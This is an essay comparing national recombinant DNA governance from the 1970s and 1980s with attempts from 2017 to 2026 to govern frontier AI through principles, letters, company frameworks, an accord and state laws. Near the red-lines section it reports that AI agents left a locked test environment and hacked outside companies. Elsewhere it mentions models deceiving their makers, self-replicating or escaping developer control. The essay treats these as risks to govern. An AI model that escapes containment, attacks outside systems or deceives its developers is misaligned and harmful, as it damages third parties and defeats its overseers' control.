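Governments began deciding how much power over recombinant DNA to leave with scientists in the 1970s, long before China faced that choice with edited embryos. The recombinant DNA record covers more countries over a longer period, so it is a better test of whether scientist-led governance depends on trust in scientists, low industry stakes and weak mass politics.

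The two tables compare ten countries around 1978, when most governments were issuing their first rules, and around 1988, when the first statutes were appearing. The trust scores are based on surveys, scandals and demands for outside oversight, because judging trust by whether a country kept its guidelines would be circular. Question marks show where the evidence is thin or conflicting.

Around 1978:

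| Country | Trust in scientists | Industry stakes | Mass politics | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Mixed: senators objected to NIH overseeing work it funded | Medium: first companies and a patent application | Medium: strong in some university towns | Adoption, with local ordinances |
| Britain | Mixed: unions wanted seats | Medium: drug and chemical companies involved | Medium?: strong unions, little public protest | Resistance: GMAG and safety law |
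| France | Mixed: officials relied on biologists, laboratory staff objected | Low: mostly state plans | Medium?: protest mainly inside laboratories | Adoption |
| West Germany | Mixed?: politicians accepted the evidence but felt uneasy | Low?: little interest from companies | Low | Adoption, with a bill pending |
| Denmark | High?: few signs of distrust | Low?: insulin makers not yet in production | Low | Adoption, using British rules |
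| Netherlands | Low?: politicians overruled their advisers | Low?: few laboratories | High: unions and left-wing parties | Resistance: government held research back |
| Japan | Mixed?: many general readers were hostile | Medium?: big fermentation companies, little recombinant work | Low | Adoption in 1979, with ministries |
| Australia | Mixed?: a university committee wanted compulsory rules | Low | Low | Adoption |
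| South Africa | Unknown | Low | Low?: most people had no vote | Adoption |
| Soviet Union | Unknown | None: no private companies | None: the state suppressed it | Resistance: American text, state control |

Around 1988:

| Country | Trust in scientists | Industry stakes | Mass politics | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Mixed?: broad support, little knowledge | High | Medium?: local disputes | Guidelines and local ordinances |
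| Britain | Mixed?: two laboratory smallpox outbreaks in the 1970s | High? | Low | Expert committee under safety law |
| France | Unknown | Medium: state-backed projects | Low? | Guidelines |
| West Germany | Mixed?: an inquiry wanted more outside experts | High: Hoechst's insulin plant | High: Greens, churches, local objectors | Guidelines until the Act of 1990 |
| Denmark | Unknown | High: two insulin producers | High: opposition majority in parliament | Replacement: Act of 1986 |
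| Netherlands | Unknown | Medium? | Medium? | Guidelines?, binding rules by 1993 |
| Japan | Unknown | High: large established companies | Low | Ministry guidelines |
| Australia | Unknown | Low? | Low | Voluntary guidelines |
| South Africa | Unknown | Low?: first crop trial application in 1989 | Low?: huge protests on another subject | Guidelines, with a pest law for field trials |
| Soviet Union | Unknown | None | Low?: the state still restricted it | Compulsory state rules |

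### Adoptions, replacements and exceptions

Seven of the ten countries had adopted some form of scientist-led governance by 1979. Weak mass politics is the condition that comes closest to being shared by all seven. None of these governments faced an organised national campaign when it first adopted its rules. French protest was mostly inside laboratories, and the first hearing in Cambridge, Massachusetts, took place on the day NIH released its guidelines. But almost no country had such a campaign in the mid-1970s, so its absence in these seven could be a coincidence.

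Industry had little at stake in most of the adoptions, though not in the American one. Trust was not clearly high in any of them, even in Denmark, whose high score mainly reflects a lack of complaints.

The Dutch case helps separate the effect of protest from that of industry. Russell reports that the Dutch government ignored its advisers' recommendations after trade unions and left-wing parties lobbied it, and asked for "the greatest possible restraint" instead. Dutch biologists mostly had to use recombinant DNA that others had isolated and purified, or do their experiments abroad. The restrictions eased only after the government changed, and then mainly for work at the two lowest containment levels. Only seven Dutch laboratories were doing this research in 1980, compared with 45 in Britain, so politicians overruled scientists even without a large industry.

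Industry alone did not produce a statute either. Japan had large companies but weak protest, and it kept guidelines until 2003. Denmark and West Germany had high industrial stakes and strong protest, and were the first of the ten to pass dedicated national laws. This suggests that the combination mattered more than either condition alone.

The later replacements fit this pattern less well. France legislated in 1992 because of European directives and Japan in 2003 because of an international treaty, both without strong protest. Industry stakes were high in every replacement on recombinant DNA, from Denmark's to Japan's, since companies were by then selling products or preparing to. But the United States had a large industry and never passed a national statute, so high stakes may be necessary for a statute, though they are not sufficient. China's 2020 criminal ban on implanting edited embryos,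 which concerned a different technology, followed a scandal and needed neither a threatened industry nor a mass movement.

### Why West Germany is the best evidence

Denmark and Japan differ in so many ways that comparing them can prove little. West Germany is a better test because its government tried to pass a law twice, giving up in 1981 and succeeding in 1990. Both times, the country had the same constitution, the same public bodies paid for most academic research, and scientists held a majority on the ZKBS. None of these factors can explain by itself why the second attempt succeeded.

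Party politics cannot easily explain it either. A Social Democratic minister's bill failed, and a government led by the Christian Democrats, who were closer to business, passed the law. Reassuring evidence about ordinary laboratory work had also accumulated during those years, which should have made legislation less likely.

But protest had grown, and opponents now had seats in the Bundestag and could delay industrial permits. Companies planning expensive plants began to want a law only after protest had put their permits at risk.

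Protest is harder to separate from the move out of the laboratory. Hoechst's neighbours had no plant to object to until the company wanted to build one, and field trials raised questions that experiments with weakened bacteria could not answer. West Germany is therefore good evidence against explanations based on something that stayed constant, but it does not show which of the changes were responsible.

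### What surveys can say about trust

International surveys began early enough to cover the first decisions, but their questions were about science in general. In April and May 1977, interviewers questioned 9,000 people in the nine countries of the European Community. According to Europhysics News' *Public Attitudes to Science* (1977), 69 per cent called science one of the most important factors in improving daily life, and 67 per cent thought its civilian uses could have very dangerous consequences.

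The answers were "remarkably standard from one country to another". Britain, France, West Germany, Denmark and the Netherlands all took part, yet they went on to govern recombinant DNA quite differently. General confidence in science therefore cannot explain why their approaches differed.

A second survey, run in late 1978 as part of the European Commission's Eurobarometer polling series, asked people how important and beneficial they thought genetics research was. This question came closer to the subject, but it does not measure willingness to let biologists write the rules, because someone can think research is beneficial and still want an inspector to oversee it.

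Surveys about control came later. Marlier (1994) compares European results from 1991 and 1993 and finds massive demand for government control in every country. In a European Commission poll of 12,800 people, reported in The Independent, more than 85 per cent wanted governments to regulate the new genetics. Feelings were strongest in Denmark and the Netherlands and weakest in Portugal, Italy and Spain. The Danish result fits the country's early statute, but Danes had already had a long public argument about genetic engineering, so their concern could have been a result of the politics as well as a cause.

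American surveys suggest a different problem, that many people had no settled opinion. The Scientist's *US Doesn't Know Beans About Genes* describes a poll for the drug company Novo in which 80 per cent did not know enough about genetic engineering to comment on its regulation, including 39 per cent who had never heard of it. Most people still supported the research, but this can hardly be called trust in scientists' judgement of a particular danger.

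The Dutch score in the first table relies on largely circular reasoning. The evidence that politicians distrusted their expert advisers is mainly that they overruled them, but distrust is supposed to explain why they did so. The politicians may instead have trusted the experts' facts and given more weight to the unions' votes.

Guidelines seem to last only where officials are willing to rely on scientists' advice. Officials may do so because they trust scientists, or because nobody else in the government understands the experiments. Public trust was probably not necessary, since Japan's guidelines survived widespread doubts about regulation.

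### When companies protected guidelines

In 1984, the Office of Technology Assessment's *Health, Safety, and Environmental Regulation* compared for the US Congress how recombinant DNA guidelines affected companies in the United States, Japan, West Germany, Britain, France and Switzerland. As written, the American, Japanese and French guidelines covered only government-funded research, although Russell writes that France's agreement with its research institutions in effect covered industry too.

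The Office of Technology Assessment found no publicised case of a company breaking the guidelines and concluded that companies saw compliance as in their own interest. Companies may have broken them privately, since nobody was checking systematically. But the conclusion makes sense, because the rules required little by then, with more than 85 per cent of American recombinant DNA work at the lowest containment levels, and a company that followed them gave Congress less reason to write stricter ones.

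Japanese companies had more to complain about. They needed government permission to grow modified organisms in volumes above 20 litres, and only six had obtained it. Other rules restricted which organisms they could use. These restrictions should have given companies a strong incentive to seek a law with clearer rights, but they could get what they needed from revised guidelines. In 1983, the government's science council was expected to recommend dropping the special permission requirement and sorting large facilities into two safety classes.

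Financial stakes could therefore lead companies to support or oppose a statute. American drug manufacturers defended guidelines that left them largely free, whereas Hoechst wanted a statute once citizens had found a way to stop its plant. Contrary to the original condition, money alone does not bring a law. A better test is whether following guidelines is still enough for a company to get permission to operate.

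### Protest needs a way in

Many people who objected to recombinant DNA research had no influence on it. Russell describes an unofficial vote in the molecular biology department of the Pasteur Institute in Paris. About 30 per cent opposed building a special laboratory for the work. A wider poll that included technicians and junior scientists found 80 per cent against, but the department's governing committee decided to go ahead.

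In Massachusetts, by contrast, towns could stop activities that threatened public health. Danish opposition parties could outvote a minority government, and West German citizens could challenge a permit in court. In all three places, protest reached people who could halt the work or force a government to act.

Ely, Friedrich and colleagues (2022), in *Governing Agricultural Biotechnologies in the United States, the United Kingdom, and Germany*, call such openings "opportunity structures", meaning the changing social, legal and political frameworks in which people can argue about a controversial technology. The study follows crop regulation from 1986 to January 2021 and uses these openings to explain why policies changed within a country. The idea also fits the earlier disputes over laboratories and factories. The danger is that, after a protest succeeds, one can always find an opening that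 explains its success.

The explanation is more reliable when the opening existed before the dispute, as it did with the Massachusetts health powers, the Danish party balance and the German constitution. Switzerland shows that an opening is not enough. Swiss citizens can force national votes, yet an academy of medical scientists ran the country's recombinant DNA policy through a commission of experts. When Swiss biologists met to discuss the guidelines in April 1977, some speakers wanted them to be legally binding and the public to take part in decisions. The meeting overwhelmingly accepted the guidelines as they were, and Switzerland still had guidelines in 1984.

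The condition about mass politics holds up best in a two-part form, in which scientists are likely to lose control when many people object and can reach an institution with power over the work. The Pasteur staff objected in large numbers but had no such institution to turn to. Swiss critics could reach one, but there were apparently too few of them.

### Other explanations

Falling estimates of risk explain much of what happened between 1977 and 1984. By 1984, according to the Office of Technology Assessment, most experts thought the original fears had been drastically overstated, and nobody had found evidence of harm to people or the environment. This helps explain why governments relaxed their guidelines and why the first American and West German bills failed. To explain why Denmark and West Germany legislated afterwards, one must add that the reassuring evidence was mainly about laboratories.

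Control of research money explains how guidelines could work without a law. Russell found that most countries enforced their rules through grants, rarely legislated, and often left industry to comply voluntarily. Governments considered new laws but usually rejected them or failed to agree, partly because estimates of the danger kept changing. Funding explains less about the differences between countries. Finland apparently had guidelines without even a funding sanction, while Hungary made the American rules legally enforceable even though only one or two laboratories were doing the work.

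Grants also became a somewhat weaker means of control as work moved into companies. Japan's ministries could use their power over product licences instead. West Germany had no equally simple substitute, but this mattered politically only when citizens began to challenge Hoechst's permits.

Containment better explains the timing. Committees could require specific containment measures, and laboratories in Tokyo and Boston could apply them in much the same way. All six countries in the Office of Technology Assessment's comparison used four levels of physical containment. A modified crop in a field has no equivalent barrier. Denmark's 1986 Act regulated factories and banned most releases but did not cover research, as one would expect if guidelines failed where containment ended.

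But governments responded to the same problem differently. American officials regulated modified crops and drugs mainly as products under existing laws, while Japan extended its guidelines. The limits of containment can explain why the 1976 rules were no longer enough, but not why some governments replaced them with dedicated statutes.

Political tradition may explain that choice. Jasanoff (2008), in *Trading Uncertainties*, distinguishes three ways of seeing biotechnology. American officials treated it as a series of products and left much of the risk to the market. British officials treated genetic modification as a process that needed special care, partly because the state would have to look after anyone the process harmed. In Germany, critics worried that a programme joining science, industry and the state might lead to abuses of power, and Germany responded with detailed legislation.

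*In the democracies of DNA* (Jasanoff, 2005) describes these political cultures as "robust and coherent". That helps explain why similar worries led to a statute in one country and an advisory committee in another, but it is less useful for explaining sudden changes, such as West Germany's reversal within a decade. *The Regulation of GMOs in Europe and the United States* argues that the two sides of the Atlantic largely exchanged styles. European regulation became contentious and suspicious of industry and science, as American regulation had been until the mid-1980s, while American officials began cooperating with companies as Europeans had during the 1970s.

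Herbert Gottweis's *Governing Molecules* (1998) explains change more easily. It emphasises competing stories about genetic engineering, such as the key to economic growth or a threat to society. In this account, scientists lost authority when their story about a manageable laboratory hazard no longer seemed to cover the subject. That fits the German debate of the 1980s, although it is hard to tell whether a new story caused the change or spread because people already wanted one.

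Susan Wright's emphasis on the power of companies, scientists and unions fits the relaxation of British rules after 1978 and the failure of the American bills. The German Act is harder to reconcile with this view, because powerful companies and research organisations had resisted a law for years and could not prevent it, although they did shape its terms.

International competition mostly explains why rules became similar. Biologists in every country could argue that stricter rules at home would send the work abroad, and from 1988 the European Commission used a similar argument about trade to propose common laws. But competition did not always weaken the rules or align them quickly. Russell judged the Dutch guidelines in 1981 probably the toughest in the world, and industry there was already unhappy about them.

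### Few cases, with many links between them

The ten countries provide far fewer than ten independent tests, because several governments used the same American or British text and members of EMBO advised more than one national committee. European directives later pushed twelve member states in the same direction at once. France's 1992 law is weak evidence about French politics because it partly reflects decisions Denmark and West Germany had already made.

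The conditions also varied together. No country in the 1988 table combines strong protest with low industry stakes, and the Dutch case from the 1970s has doubtful scores for both trust and industry. No clear case combines high trust with strong protest, which would best test whether confidence in scientists can protect their authority.

Some results depend on judgement. Britain's score for mass politics could reasonably be low, since its unions bargained with ministers and did not organise large protests. Britain would then count as having altered the American arrangement without mass pressure. The finding about West Germany is more robust because it does not depend on Britain's score.

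### Did the model breed distrust?

The three conditions concern whether guidelines survive, but guidelines that survive can still do harm. In *Taking responsibility*, Hurlbut (2025) argues that this happened with Asilomar. Self-regulation may win the public's acquiescence for a while, Hurlbut argues, but it has ultimately produced "reactive distrust". Scientists celebrate the meeting because it seemed to secure both public trust and their own freedom.

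Shobita Parthasarathy, who directs a science policy programme at the University of Michigan, made a related criticism in a *Science* editorial for the conference's fiftieth anniversary. The Ford School of Public Policy's *Viewing Asilomar from the Global South* (2025) summarises it. She argues that the meeting reinforced the belief that only scientific experts should guide the rules, and that physical risk should be their main concern. Many countries in the Global South saw the problem differently. Civil society groups involved local farmers in the debate. Some governments contested companies' intellectual property rights over modified crops, and others imposed moratoria or bans.

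In a talk that February, Parthasarathy listed subjects Asilomar had neglected, including the concentration of farming in fewer hands and the privatisation of public resources. The Ford School of Public Policy's *Parthasarathy speaks at AAAS Annual meeting about Asilomar's legacy* (2025) quotes her as saying that people feel the effects of science policy but have little chance to shape it, and that this is causing "a growing crisis of public trust".

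The country comparison supports the claim about acquiescence, which did not mean approval in Japan or at the Pasteur Institute. Japanese guidelines lasted although few people thought existing regulations protected them, and the Pasteur Institute went ahead despite objections from its own staff.

The evidence that Asilomar caused distrust is weaker. If self-regulation by scientists made people suspicious, the United States, where Asilomar took place, should have had an especially bitter fight over modified crops. Yet Jasanoff describes their introduction there as rapid and largely uncontested. Hostility was more pronounced in Britain than elsewhere in Europe, although Britain had given unions and the public seats on GMAG. British officials had also wrongly assured people that mad cow disease posed no threat to humans. That failure of official expertise explains British distrust more directly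 than Asilomar does.

Hurlbut and Parthasarathy could answer that the damage was broader than the reaction to crops in two countries. Scientists may have learned from Asilomar to treat public objections anywhere as misunderstandings of risk. That would be harmful even if researchers could not use surveys to trace it to a single meeting.

Paul Berg defended the original decision on simpler grounds. Distillations' *An Absolute Good?* (2025) recounts that he was reluctant to say whether he regretted raising the alarm, and that in 1977 he said it had been right in the circumstances. This defends the pause and the safety rules well enough, since nobody could measure the danger in 1974, but it does not address who should have taken part.

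In 1984 the Office of Technology Assessment defended molecular biologists against the charge of exclusivity. It thought they had gained the public's confidence by bringing other experts and the public into the decisions. But most of that participation came after Asilomar, when NIH held hearings and Fredrickson consulted a wider panel. If the assessment is right, it also supports the critics, because confidence grew as the process became less exclusive.

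Historians still disagree about how to remember the 1975 Asilomar conference. In *A Scientific Reckoning Returns* (Cernea Clark, 2025), the historian Luis Campos describes three competing accounts, in which it was a model of responsibility, a needless disruption of research, or an elitist attempt to avoid oversight. Campos helped organise an anniversary summit at Asilomar in February 2025, which drew more than 300 people, including social scientists, artists, regulators and young researchers. Participants discussed biological weapons, a topic the 1975 organisers had excluded.

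Each of the summit's 27 "entreaties", or requests for engagement, needed support from only a tenth of the participants. Making Science Public's *Asilomar 1975 and 2025*, a blog post from August 2026, welcomes this openness to disagreement but notes that signing an entreaty committed nobody to anything. The biologists of 1975 had promised to restrict their own experiments, and NIH could turn that promise into conditions for its grants. The post also criticizes the 1975 scientists for writing their promise with almost no public involvement. A broader meeting could have made binding promises too, but only if the people who controlled the research had been willing to accept terms that others helped to write.

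## Attempts to repeat Asilomar for AI, 2017 to 2026

In January 2017 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on dangers from powerful technologies, brought AI researchers, company leaders and other specialists together for three days at Asilomar, the conference centre where biologists had written their safety rules in 1975. The meeting produced a list of 23 principles, and GeekWire compared the two meetings in its report on them. Since then researchers, companies and governments have tried other versions of the same idea, including a call for a moratorium, talks between Chinese and Western scientists, and company pledges.

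### The 2017 principles

The meeting was a sequel to a 2015 conference in Puerto Rico, according to CSER (2017), a Cambridge centre that studies threats to human survival. The centre's three founders took part: the astronomer Martin Rees, the philosopher Huw Price and Jaan Tallinn, a software engineer who helped create Skype. Economists, lawyers and ethicists also came, making the group more varied than the molecular biologists of 1975. The organisers kept a principle only if at least 90 per cent of those present supported it.

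This threshold favoured general statements that few people would object to. The Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017) contains five principles on research, thirteen on ethics and values, and five on longer-term issues. They cover privacy, the sharing of economic gains, and weapons, which the 1975 organisers had kept off the programme. One principle is that teams should cooperate "to avoid corner-cutting on safety standards", but it does not define those standards.

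In 1974, biologists named two types of experiment and held off on them. Nobody at the 2017 meeting agreed to stop any work, and an AI researcher could sign all 23 principles without changing what they worked on.

The principles also had no equivalent of containment. One calls for "strict safety and control measures" on AI systems designed to improve or copy themselves in ways that could rapidly make them more capable or more numerous, but it does not specify those measures. A biologist in 1976 could look up an experiment in a table and find that it needed a P3 laboratory and a weakened host. Biologists did not know how dangerous their organisms were, but they knew the danger was that one might escape. AI researchers had no comparable table in 2017, and one would have been hard to write because they disagreed about what the danger was and whether it would arise within their lifetimes.

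Finally, no funder enforced the principles. About 1,200 AI and robotics researchers and more than 2,300 other people signed them, but signing only required adding a name to a web page. A public agency could not easily have taken NIH's role in enforcing rules, because companies such as Google and Facebook already paid for much of the leading research. California's legislature endorsed the principles in a nonbinding resolution in 2018.

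### Principles in Beijing

In May 2019 the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a research institute backed by the science ministry and the city government, published the Beijing AI Principles. It wrote them with Peking and Tsinghua universities, two institutes of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, and an industry alliance that included Baidu, Alibaba and Tencent. The 15 principles cover research, use and governance. Like the Asilomar list, they warn against a race between developers and encourage work on the risks of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people.

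There is some evidence that these ideas came from the Asilomar principles. The principles were available in Chinese, and Zeng Yi, the Academy of Sciences researcher who led the work in Beijing, had published a worldwide comparison of AI principles the year before. However, his comparison covered dozens of documents, many with themes in common, so Asilomar was probably one influence among several.

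Within weeks, in June 2019, an expert committee under China's science ministry issued its own eight governance principles for AI. The committee was chaired by Xue Lan, a public policy scholar at Tsinghua. Scientists and other experts could therefore write principles in China much as they could in California, but in China they did so partly at the government's request. Neither set of principles gave them power over anyone's research.

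### Open letters and red lines

The closest imitation of the 1974 moratorium was an open letter published in March 2023. In it, the Future of Life Institute asked all AI laboratories to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The institute quoted the Asilomar principles and complained that nobody was planning for advanced AI with the care they called for. Almost 32,000 people have signed the letter, including Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited computer scientists in the world.

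No major laboratory paused training after the 2023 letter. The eleven biologists who signed the 1974 letter worked with recombinant DNA or in closely related research, and Berg had already postponed his own experiment. Most people who signed the 2023 letter were not training the kind of model they wanted paused. Elon Musk signed it and launched an AI company, xAI, later that year. The signatories seem to have expected a refusal, since they asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not quickly agree to one.

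Two later statements were much shorter. In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a single sentence saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, which committed them to nothing. The Center for AI Safety, which had organised that statement, described the signatories of a 2025 statement as the broadest group yet for a letter on AI safety, with five Nobel laureates, religious leaders and politicians from both left and right. The 2025 statement called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was "broad scientific consensus" that it would be safe and "strong public buy-in". These conditions resemble those set at the 2015 summit on gene editing, which also required evidence of safety and wide social agreement. In both cases scientists asked for more public authority than the biologists of 1975 had thought necessary.

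Other scientists have tried to agree across political systems on specific limits for AI. The International Dialogues on AI Safety began in Britain in October 2023. Their organisers included Bengio, Stuart Russell of Berkeley, and Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin of Tsinghua. In Beijing in March 2024 the participants proposed "red lines" under which no AI system should copy or improve itself without human approval, seek power improperly, help people build weapons of mass destruction, carry out seriously damaging cyberattacks on its own, or deceive its makers about its abilities. Later meetings in Venice and Shanghai discussed how to verify compliance with such limits.

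These dialogues look more like EMBO's network than the 2017 meeting did. The participants knew one another, and some, such as Xue Lan, advised their governments. But EMBO's members could recommend a finished American text that national research agencies were ready to enforce, and the AI scientists had no such text. Nobody was responsible for deciding whether a system had crossed a red line. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had left a locked test environment and hacked at least two outside companies (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026). This was close to crossing the red line on cyberattacks, which covered only attacks that caused serious harm.

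### Companies write their own thresholds

Governments had meanwhile begun collecting promises from companies. By the end of 2023, fifteen American companies had made voluntary commitments on AI to President Biden. Apple joined them in July 2024, according to the White House (2024). The British and South Korean governments hosted a summit in Seoul in May 2024, where sixteen companies from North America, Europe, the Middle East and Asia, including Zhipu AI of China, made more detailed commitments.

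The Seoul companies were mostly frontier AI developers, which train the most capable general-purpose models. Each agreed to publish a safety framework describing which risks it considered intolerable, how it would test for them, and what it would do as a model approached the company's own risk threshold. Each also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risk below that threshold.

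Requiring stronger safeguards for models that can do more dangerous things is the nearest thing in AI to graded containment, which required a more secure laboratory for primate DNA than for plant DNA. Anthropic made the link explicit in its first framework, published in 2023, when it named its categories AI Safety Levels and modelled them loosely on the American biosafety levels, the successors to NIH's P1 to P4.

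But company frameworks lack the 1976 arrangement's separation between researcher and judge. Under that arrangement, scientists from other institutions checked a biologist's plans against rules she had not written. Under a company framework, researchers may set the thresholds and run the tests, but they all work for the company that wants to release the model, and its executives or board make the final decision. This is company self-regulation, and it would be closer to governance by scientists if outside researchers could delay a release.

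Asilomar and the AI efforts differed in who could say no, but there are good reasons not to idealise the older arrangement. The biologists were not disinterested either, since some of them stood to profit from the technique, and employees of AI companies know their systems better than almost anyone outside.

International statements have since shifted further in the companies' favour. MeriTalk notes that the 28 signatories at the first AI summit, held in Britain in 2023, concentrated on safety, whereas the New Delhi summit's declaration of February 2026 stressed "industry-led voluntary measures". The American delegation announced its "rejection of global governance" at that summit, in the words of the White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026). In September 2026 ministers of the G20, a group of large economies, issued *The AI Prosperity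 Compact* (G20 Research Group, 2026), which begins with AI's promise for industry and economic growth. All the members, including China, also endorsed non-binding principles, backed by the United States, that favour light regulation and discourage new agencies. China endorsed these principles while keeping compulsory rules of its own, so they are a poor guide to what each government does at home.

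### American employees ask for a way to slow down

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI's disclosure, employees of frontier AI developers published the statement "Pacing the Frontier". All 1,134 people who signed on the first day worked at companies building frontier models, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026). By early August, Willison (2026) was citing 1,324 signatories. They included Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta.

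The 2017 principles called for strict measures against the danger that AI systems would take over the work of designing their successors, which could then improve faster than people could understand or control. In 2026, the people building the systems wrote that the world still "lacks the technical and governance tools" to control the pace.

The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to build tools for slowing development if that became necessary (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). They did not offer to pause. No company could credibly slow down alone, because a less cautious rival would gain ground, so they wanted neutral guidance and a way to verify that everyone was following it. The Decoder adds that the signatories agreed on little beyond this request.

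In 1974 biologists could pause their experiments first and ask NIH for rules afterwards. They had rivals too, but a few months' delay did not threaten anyone's company. A researcher at OpenAI or Google cannot pause a training run by deciding not to work on it. In *Pacing the Frontier*, akrolsmir's (2026) copy of the first day's list has 267 anonymous entries. People can have many reasons for withholding their names, but an anonymous signature on the Berg letter is hard to imagine, because the letter's force came from who was willing to give up the experiments.

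Companies were more willing to discuss slowing down than to start doing it. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by the blogger thezvi, reprints OpenAI's endorsement of the statement, which said that AI development might one day accelerate so much that the world would need to "pace the rate of AI advancement". Axios reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the July break-in had forced the company to pause its model training. OpenAI paused unilaterally after an accident and decided when the pause would end.

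In a September letter on the website of the New York State Assembly (2026), the state legislators who led the drafting of three AI laws asked the frontier developers to go further and work together on coordinated pacing, which they wrote was probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe. Lawmakers rarely say that something other than their own statutes is probably the only solution. Their laws mostly require companies to disclose what they are doing and were not written to stop a race.

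### The White House accord

The federal government chose company self-regulation. On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, using the administration's new name for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers:

- The company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and after release.
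- An internal team checks that this monitoring works.
- An independent external auditor or evaluator checks it again.
- An independent committee of the company's board receives the reports and makes sure that problems are fixed.

The accord creates no legal duty, though Trump called it "morally binding". The signatories agreed that turning the measures into law might eventually make sense. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Amodei called the accord only "a start", while David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, said the companies were "accepting responsibility".

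The accord had no dates until December, when the companies met the administration's AI task force. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, gives the deadlines:

| Deadline | What each company promised |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor, and announce a timetable for technical controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls, and aim to hold a board committee meeting on compliance |

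The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. Each company hires its own auditor and sets its own minimum standards, so an auditor could find that a company fully complies with weak rules. The NIH committee of 1976 also relied on institutions to police themselves, but it first gave them all the same rules.

The companies are less free than the accord suggests. In June 2026 Trump had signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, under which developers can choose to give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other partners. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are powerful enough to qualify, using classified tests of their hacking ability. By its own terms, the order does not authorise compulsory licensing. Yet that summer, Nolan reports, Anthropic had to suspend two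 models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and officials' concerns forced OpenAI to delay the full release of one of its models.

Federal officials therefore have a stronger sanction than NIH had, since NIH could only withhold money. They also explain their use of it less. Fredrickson published the guidelines and the reasons for them in 1976, whereas in September 2026 advocacy organisations were still asking Trump to release the framework for reviewing models and objecting to a confidential process (ARI, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026).

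The federal government has resisted scientist-led governance of AI, even though the United States invented this kind of governance. It still prefers rules without a statute, but it has given the scientists' role to companies and lets security officials intervene. The task force's chairman, Jay Clayton, is the director of national intelligence and a lawyer, whereas Fredrickson, the official who had the final word in 1976, was a medical researcher.

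### Three state laws

California, New York and Illinois have passed AI statutes. California's came first, after Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter bill in 2024 and asked a group of academics and policy experts for advice. The resulting law, SB 53, adopted important parts of their report, according to Davis Wright Tremaine (2025). The legislature made the decisions and used the experts as advisers, as most governments do with scientists.

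| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, with the main duties from 2028 |
| Time to report a serious incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Compulsory outside audit | No | No | Yes, every year from 2028 |

The three laws apply mainly to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and place their heaviest duties on companies with annual revenue above $500 million. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) explains that all three address catastrophes, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control.

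Suppose a large company in California trains a model and its tests suggest the model could give expert help with a biological weapon. *California SB 53 September 2025* (AGORA, 2025) requires the company to have published a framework that defines its own threshold for this danger and describes its safeguards. The company must follow that framework and, when it releases the model, publish a summary of the risk assessment that says how far outsiders were involved. If it uses the model only internally, it must still send the state summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk from that use, normally every three months. It does not need permission to release the model. Release would be illegal if the company had promised in its framework to withhold such a model, but a company that had promised less could release the same model legally.

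California has made companies' own standards enforceable, whereas the biologist with the chicken gene in 1977 had to meet a standard that other people had set. The legislators wrote in the law's findings that major developers had already established safety frameworks voluntarily, but that their reporting was not consistent or sufficient. The promise companies made in Seoul thus became a legal duty in California in January 2026, less than two years later.

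Illinois added the annual audit, but NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) points out that auditors will check only whether a company follows its own published framework, not whether its safeguards are good enough. New York's legislature also passed an audit requirement, but the state dropped it after months of negotiation heavily influenced by industry. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), the state did create an office in its financial regulator with power to write further rules. That office could one day set a common standard, which the other two laws lack.

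Companies were divided over these laws. Several technology associations opposed the Illinois audit because qualified auditors and agreed methods did not yet exist. Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the bill. OpenAI saw the nearly identical state laws as the basis of a national standard, which it called "reverse federalism", according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*. Universities had also wanted uniform rules for recombinant DNA research in 1977, when they asked Congress to act because they feared a different ordinance in every town. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that Illinois reserved AI regulation to the state, so its cities could not impose their own rules as Cambridge had on Harvard.

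The White House has proposed legislation that would replace state AI laws with federal standards and create no new regulator, according to AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026). Congress had not enacted it when AGORA collected the text in July.

The state laws replaced voluntary rules with statutes, but companies had set those rules for themselves. No American state or federal agency had ever left the safety of frontier AI to a committee of independent scientists.

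### Scientists draft a code for the European Union

The European Union passed its AI Act in 2024, before it had any detailed rules for general-purpose models. The Act requires developers of these models to document them, have a policy for complying with copyright law, and publish a summary of the training data. Developers of models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for models trained with more than 10^25 operations, must also test for serious dangers, reduce them, report serious incidents, and protect the model from theft. That threshold is a tenth of the American states' figure, so it covers more models.

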